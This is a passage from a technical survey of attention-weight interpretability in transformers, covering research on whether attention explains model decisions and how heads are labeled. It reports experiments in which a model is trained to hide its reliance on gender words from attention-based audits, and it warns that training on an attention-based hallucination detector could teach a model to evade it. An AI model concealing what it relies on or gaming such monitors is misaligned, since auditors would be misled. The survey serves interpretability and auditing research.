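$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} a_j\Big)$$

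Here $I$ is the set of words to hide and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if these words get no attention weight, and it grows without limit as their share of it approaches one.

Their experiments included a transformer, BERT. In one task, BERT predicted the gender of the person in a biography, with labels derived from the pronouns. Its accuracy was 100 percent with the pronouns and 72.8 percent without them. The penalty cut the average attention on pronouns from 80.8 percent to less than 0.001 percent, but accuracy was still 99.9 percent. Penalizing the head with the most attention on pronouns worked just as well, so checking the heads one by one would not have revealed that BERT still relied on these words.

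Pruthi and colleagues traced how simpler models did this. A BiLSTM passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, and it still classified more than 99 percent of biographies correctly with the pronouns' weights set to zero. A model without mixing between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset the small weights. Norm-based analysis, which multiplies weights by value norms, should reveal the longer vectors but not the information passed to neighbouring words.

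In a small study, three graduate students judged predictions of whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The models relied partly on gender. With the original attention highlighted, the students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. With the manipulated attention highlighted, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated the highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original.

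Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that attention weights are misleading in models trained the ordinary way. But it does show that an auditor can learn almost nothing from low attention to a sensitive word without knowing how the developer trained the model.

### What carries over to transformers

The correlations in BiLSTM models are weak evidence of how large the same correlations would be in a language model with a thousand heads, but the reason they are low is more likely to apply there too. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average tau between weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the BiLSTM spreads information across the words, so the weight on a vector can no longer be read as the weight on the corresponding word.

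Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found the same contrast with another method. They removed word or sentence vectors at the attention layer, starting with the largest weight, until the model's decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. In models whose encoder mixes context, it often took many. For every such model, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

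Removing only the vector with the largest weight rarely changed the model's decision. In models that attended to whole sentences, 84 to 90 percent of decisions stayed the same both when the researchers removed the highest-weighted sentence and when they removed a random one. Several sentences often support the same answer, so a small effect doesn't necessarily mean the weights were wrong.

Transformers also mix context before most of their attention layers, so the same caution applies, especially in deep layers. But Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multi-head attention might behave differently. They also warn that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for language models, where almost any change could alter the next word.

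The type of attention may matter too. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information each word's vector carried about the model's output. In BiLSTM models with additive attention, which computes scores with a small network, vectors with larger weights tended to carry more information. This tendency was weaker with scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. But in the classification tasks Wen and colleagues used a simplified version without queries, so the result is only weak evidence about transformers. When two weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to which vector carried more information.

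The algebra of alternative weights applies to any single attention head in a transformer. If another row of weights gives the same head output, every later layer receives the same vector and the answer can't change. Finding weights that change the head output but not the answer is probably harder than in 2019, because more has to stay the same. A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, while a binary classifier produces one number.

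### A record, a ranking or a cause

Attention weights are an exact record of what a head computed, apart from rounding. They remain exact even when a different row of weights would have given the same output, as (0, 1, 0) might in place of (0.5, 0, 0.5). But the weights apply to positions rather than words, which is why Abdelhalim and colleagues gave up trying to read the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog" from attention weights.

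The evidence is weaker for the claim that weights rank the inputs by importance. In the removal tests that Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran on four language models, raw weights identified important tokens less well than measures that included the value vectors. A row of attention weights also doesn't depend on which answer is being explained. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head's last row is the same whether one asks why "Mary" got a high logit or why "John" got a low one. Ranking the inputs for a specific answer requires a measure that depends on that answer, such as a gradient or an ablation.

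A causal claim requires changing the weights, as in the patching and knockout experiments described earlier. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which tests GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT, first verifies that the intervention redistributed attention (16 to 24 percent of it) and then checks whether behaviour changed in the predicted direction. Without the first check, an unchanged answer might only mean that the intervention had failed to shift attention.

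Researchers sometimes infer importance from a change in attention, for example after fine-tuning (further training on one task). Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation tasks. They measured how much each head's attention rows changed and averaged the changes within each layer. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered to the task, and kept the 400 with the highest estimates.

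The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the most important connections, and importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention. Because gradients only approximate the effect of an intervention, Li and colleagues checked the 400 connections by patching, which replaced their values with those from corrupted inputs. This lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent, while patching 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67 percent.

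This is good evidence against treating the layer with the largest change in attention as the place where a model learned a task. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because one head can change a lot without moving the layer's average much. The importance scores also include MLPs, so a layer can rank high for reasons unrelated to attention. Putting the old attention patterns back into the fine-tuned model would test more directly whether the changes mattered.

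The same study also measures how far induction heads, identified by their attention patterns alone, overlap with the heads among the top 400 connections. The overlap is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For GPT-2 Small, it was 16.7 percent on one question-answering dataset and 2.0 percent on one sentiment dataset.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the group sizes. On the question-answering dataset, 24 of the 144 heads were induction heads and 109 were important, so an overlap of 16.7 percent means that 19 of the 24 induction heads were important. A random choice of 24 heads would include about 18 important ones. On the sentiment dataset, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were important, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Induction heads were therefore about as likely as other heads to be important on the first task, and less likely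 on the second.

### Detecting errors without explaining them

Attention weights can also help predict whether an answer is wrong. This requires only a reliable correlation, so it avoids most of the debate.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built a detector from a measure of how far each row is from an even spread. For a row of $T$ positions with entropy $H$, it is

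$$D = \ln T - H$$

In the worked row, $D$ is 1.39 − 0.67, or 0.72 nats. The detector averages $D$ over the answer's tokens to get one value per head. A logistic regression, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, then combines these values into a probability that the answer is correct. A penalty on its coefficients leaves most heads unused.

The usual score for such detectors, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. With three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the detector scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It scored about 0.84 on trivia questions and about 0.79 on questions that require combining several facts. On school mathematics, it scored between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model.

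The measure grows with text length if entropy stays the same, so the detector might have been responding to length. For one model on the trivia questions, van Dijk found that neither prompt length nor answer length predicted correctness much better than chance. The attention sink may also affect the measure. Because the measure includes the first token, a high value may mean that a head is idle rather than focused on a particular word. That would change what the signal means without making the detector less accurate.

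The results don't show that the selected heads cause the errors. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients from the detector's inputs raised its score slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many other heads carry the same information. No head was selected on all four datasets, and no combination of layer and head number was selected in all three models. Van Dijk describes the result as a predictive signal and makes no causal claim. There is also no simple rule that high concentration in a certain head means a wrong answer.

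The published detection scores come from training and testing on the same dataset, and the variation in selected heads suggests that a detector trained on trivia may do worse on medical questions. A detector would also need retesting after any fine-tuning, since fine-tuning changes attention patterns. Developers should be careful about using its output as a training target, because the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to change its attention weights and keep making the same errors.

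## Describing what a single head does

Calling a head an "induction head" implies that it will behave in a particular way on any text. The evidence for such a label is usually an average attention weight on one kind of prompt, and that weight can be surprisingly small.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a rule with six classes, including induction, previous-token and first-token heads. For each class, the rule divides a head's weight on the target positions by the weight that one position would get if the head attended evenly. The rule assigns the head to the class with the highest ratio if that ratio is at least 30. In a 1,000-token text, an even share is about 0.001, so a head could qualify as a previous-token head with only 3 percent of its weight on the previous token. In a 64-token text, it would need 48 percent.

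Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to find out what heads do on ordinary text. It displays a head's attention on many examples and runs QK attribution on them. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### An induction head that matches rhymes

The first head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem. "Gleam" has not occurred before, so ordinary induction can't explain this.

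QK attribution showed that a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit reads a line break and raises the probability of another. The head therefore finds an earlier rhyme and copies what came after it, differing from a literal induction head only in its looser matching.

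Other heads match related words, such as translations, opposites, or "aunt" and "uncle". An induction score counts only repeats of the same token, so a low score doesn't rule out induction in this broader sense.

### One head with three behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic had identified an early-layer head that helps Haiku keep track of the width of a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does at least three things:

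| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | The previous line break |
| Split years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The three cases could still be a single behaviour if the head's queries and keys were similar in all of them. To check, the researchers took the pairs of positions with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters.

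Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a hint, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. A stronger test would replace the head with three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce its output. They leave that to future work.

Even the description of the year behaviour was too broad. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, and QK attribution on individual examples suggested that the head handles all of them. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that testing only 1776, 1865 and 1945 would not have revealed.

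### One general behaviour or many

The third case is one of the heads that help Haiku choose answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, so the label "answer-selection head" was too narrow.

The OV circuit copied the content of the attended position in every example that Luger and colleagues examined. The QK circuit also followed a common template, in which a key-side feature marked some content as relevant and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce such content. But the features differed between a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers.

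Principal component analysis didn't settle whether this was one behaviour, because the vectors formed a single cloud. Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

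Researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, which is to find the thing the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, partly because their description is so loose that almost any example might seem to fit it. A precise description would let them check every example in the dataset and count the failures.

### The odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between places and people. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong.

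One test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was higher to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored nationality would do this about 20 percent of the time.

Once the averages were subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. The head therefore seems to lower the scores of the country's own cities, so the softmax gives more weight to the foreign one. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

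One example from ordinary text looked like a clear exception. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution found an Ivory Coast feature at the query position and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features to the position of "a". The later head was responding to those features rather than to the word "a" itself.

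To test this explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Suppression explains the low values for Zambia and Lusaka, but not why Ivory Coast got about three times as much weight as the typical country.

The head also behaves less consistently on ordinary text than one would expect from the 98 percent figure. Some of its examples don't involve places, and others connect places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

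### Polysemantic without superposition

The line-width head appears to be polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. In an MLP neuron, polysemanticity always involves superposition, where a network represents more features in a set of units than the units could represent separately.

A neuron's output is always a multiple of the same vector. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, later layers receive the same direction in both cases and need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, up to 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. It could write information about years in one direction and about split words in another, and later layers could distinguish them from this head's output alone.

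A polysemantic head therefore may or may not involve superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head does. Splitting the head into its separate behaviours would be enough unless it involves superposition, in which case a researcher would have to analyze it together with other heads.

### How many heads have one behaviour?

A 2024 survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small suggested that most heads have more than one function. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and examined the ten features that each head contributed to most. All ten seemed related in only 14 heads. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, and 4 had features that fell into exactly two groups.

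An experiment supported this for head L10H2, whose features involved copying numbers and completing web links. Ablating this head hurt both tasks clearly more than ablating other heads in the same layer.

The survey also showed that heads with the same label can behave differently. L5H1 and L5H5 both count as induction heads, but L5H1 mainly responds to longer matches. When the researchers changed the text so that only one token matched instead of several, L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed near 0.45.

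The counts are rough. A head with ten related features could also do something that those ten don't show, and an annotator had to judge which features were related. For example, L5H10's features all raised the probability of words that fit the context, but some of the contexts had nothing in common. The survey counted this head as polysemantic, though it could also be a general "context" head. The answer-selection head in Haiku is ambiguous in the same way.

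*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads. But the survey's figure was the share of heads that seemed to perform at least two tasks.

Results are similar in a larger model. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels, excluding attention sinks. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention weight. The sample is narrow, and heads could easily show further behaviours on other kinds of text.

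### One behaviour spread over several heads

A behaviour might also not be visible in any single head. Suppose one head divides its weight equally between "cat" and "the" and writes +1 for each in some direction. A second head puts half its weight on "the", for which it writes −1 in the same direction, and the other half on a sink, for which it writes nothing. The contributions from "the" cancel, so the two heads together move information only from "cat", but neither attention pattern shows this.

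In attention superposition, a layer's heads carry out more behaviours than there are heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that it exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are combined.

There is indirect evidence that some of what attention does is spread across several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a multi-token transcoder, which learns features that move between positions using mixtures of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head's pattern, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features connected unrelated tokens more often. Some loss was inevitable because the unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can, but that doesn't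 easily explain the size of the gap.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes second-layer heads that have the same average attention pattern but differ on individual sequences. Their effects are also not additive. The paper suggests superposition as a possible reason but calls this somewhat speculative.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) provides the best causal evidence that a behaviour can span several heads. It splits the parameter matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple components, each of which can extend across all the heads in a layer. One query component and one key component were active on nearly every token, and together they raised the attention scores of nearby positions in several heads. Removing this query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in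 every head that normally attended to them strongly, while removing any other query component had no visible effect.

The experiment shows that the behaviour extends beyond L1H1, the one head in that layer that a template score would pick out as the previous-token head. L1H1 itself puts only about 60 percent of its weight on the previous token. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from recent tokens, which may be why the model uses several of them, though the evidence for this is weak.

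Bushnaq and colleagues don't call this superposition, because the layer might not carry out more computations than it has heads. It also isn't the example Luger and colleagues want, since attention to the previous token is already visible in the individual heads.

### Replacing a layer with sparse units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can train a replacement with more and simpler ones. Three methods do this for attention layers, and they differ mainly in where the attention patterns come from:

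| Method | Source of the patterns | What a unit can show |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on attention outputs | The original heads | What the layer writes at a position |
| Multi-token transcoder | Mixtures of the original patterns | What moves, and between which positions |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Newly learned queries and keys | What moves, and partly why |

He and colleagues developed Lorsa and trained it to reproduce the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, it replaces the 32 heads of a layer with about 32,000 units, of which at most 128 are active at each position. Each unit writes in only one direction, so its value at each key position is a single number $v_j$, and its activation is

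$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Each term is the signed contribution of one key position. A heat map of these terms doesn't exaggerate the importance of positions with large attention weights but tiny value vectors.

The units can be very specific. For the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

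About a quarter of the units that He and colleagues found drew on several of the original heads. One unit that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia. Both are induction heads, so this looks more like a shared behaviour than one that neither head shows alone.

The method has several costs:

- The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer, and most of its units are inactive.
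- Units share queries and keys in groups of 64 or 128. Some groups contain units with no clear relation, so it is uncertain whether each unit can be understood separately.
- The replacement doesn't fully reproduce the layer's output, and its errors correlate with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer.
- Each replacement covers one layer, so it can't capture a behaviour that several layers share.

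All three methods can also split a behaviour too finely, because each of their units writes in only one direction. He et al. list separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian. Luger et al. point out that copying may be easier to understand as one behaviour that needs many output directions.

### Selecting heads by score or by effect

Which heads appear important also depends on how researchers select them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two kinds of head that might explain few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. The comparison covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

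They chose the first kind by induction score. They chose the second kind by causal effect, as follows:

1. Give the model ten examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and record each head's average output over many such prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

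Heads with the largest causal effect are called function-vector heads because their outputs carry a compact representation of the task. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by causal effect did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent.

The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and this affected the ablation results. At first, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

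This comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on the same kind of task. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduced this advantage but couldn't remove it.

How important a head appears also depends on the outcome measured. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The measure can behave oddly because it is a difference between two losses. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They suggested that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for in-context learning to predict.

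A head's label may not hold throughout training. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but these scores fell as the heads' causal effect grew. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that these heads replaced a simple method with a better one. Alternatively, the heads may have become polysemantic and kept induction as one of several behaviours. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance, which is hard to explain if the heads' usefulness depends on combining induction with the function-vector behaviour.

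### A stress test for head roles

Even a head with a clear causal effect may not carry the information its label implies. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, number properties, dates and clock times.

One case involved questions such as what time it will be some hours after or before a given time. Head L0H0 in Qwen looked like a good candidate for carrying the requested operation:

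| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing L0H0 and four other heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question |
| Decoding | A simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs, with 77 to 91 percent accuracy across Qwen's head sets |
| Same-prompt repair | Restoring L0H0's original output at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating it |

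Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. If the activation carried the instruction to add, this should make the model more likely to give the answer to the addition question. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, which made it about 3.4 times as likely.

Quirke concludes that the patch moved general context from one prompt to the other, not the operation. In a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338. The patch also raised the probability of unrelated distractors.

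None of the other heads or head sets that Quirke highlights passed the transfer test. In Llama, restoring one head's output repaired all the damage on questions about numbers, but transferring its activation changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of question received the full transfer test with matched controls. Each kind had 25 questions with fixed wording, and the main transfer results don't have complete confidence intervals.

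Quirke also ran positive controls to check that the method could detect information that does transfer. In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 percent. But it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, a case closer to what the main experiment required.

The second control used a small transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the intervention raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. The other two runs were inconclusive because their models hadn't formed a compact representation that the method could move. The successful run also involved the residual stream rather than an attention head.

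The results therefore don't rule out that some heads carry a reusable operation. Sen Sharma and colleagues' filter heads, for example, passed a similar test. Quirke's experiments show that researchers have to test for such an operation directly, because a head can pass the first three tests without carrying one.

### Checks for a head label

Varying the prompts is a good first check of a head's label. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned roles to heads on logic problems with two prompt orders. Changing the order raised the number of "splitting" heads in Qwen3-8B from 66 to 116, so at least 50 heads had that role with one order but not the other. A label based on a single template should name that template, at least until the head has shown the same behaviour on ordinary text.

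A description also needs to be precise enough for researchers to look for counterexamples, either inputs where it predicts strong attention but the head attends elsewhere, or strong attention that it doesn't predict. Other tasks can provide counterexamples too. Quirke's screening found heads in Qwen that seemed specific to arithmetic, but on a larger set of questions, ablating them lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by 10.0 points on control questions, mostly about time.

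For ablation and patching, the baseline should be an equal number of random heads from the same layers, as in Gandikota and colleagues' tests. Heads in different layers can have very different effects, so a labelled set may differ from random heads drawn from the whole model only because of the layers it is in. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this by using as many random heads in each layer as there are induction heads in that layer.

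*Inherited Heads* (2026) intervened on heads in Ultravox, a model that processes speech, and asked a judge which segment of the audio the output came from. The judge couldn't tell in 40.0 percent of trials without an intervention, 1.0 percent with the 100 heads chosen for their selectivity, and 69.7 percent with the 100 heads that attended most to the relevant segment. Selecting heads by total attention clearly gave a different result, but the paper acknowledges that it lacks a comparison with random heads at the same depth, so part of the harm might come from the heads' depth.

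Researchers should also evaluate heads on prompts that they didn't use to choose them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) chooses its heads on separate blocks of conversation, so no trial is used for both choosing and evaluating a head. However, its uncertainty estimates keep the chosen heads fixed, so they don't account for the chance that another sample would have led to different choices.

Repeating the selection on new prompts can measure that uncertainty, but a different set of heads or connections doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters,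 the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. So before giving two sets of heads different labels, it is worth testing each set on the prompts used to select the other.
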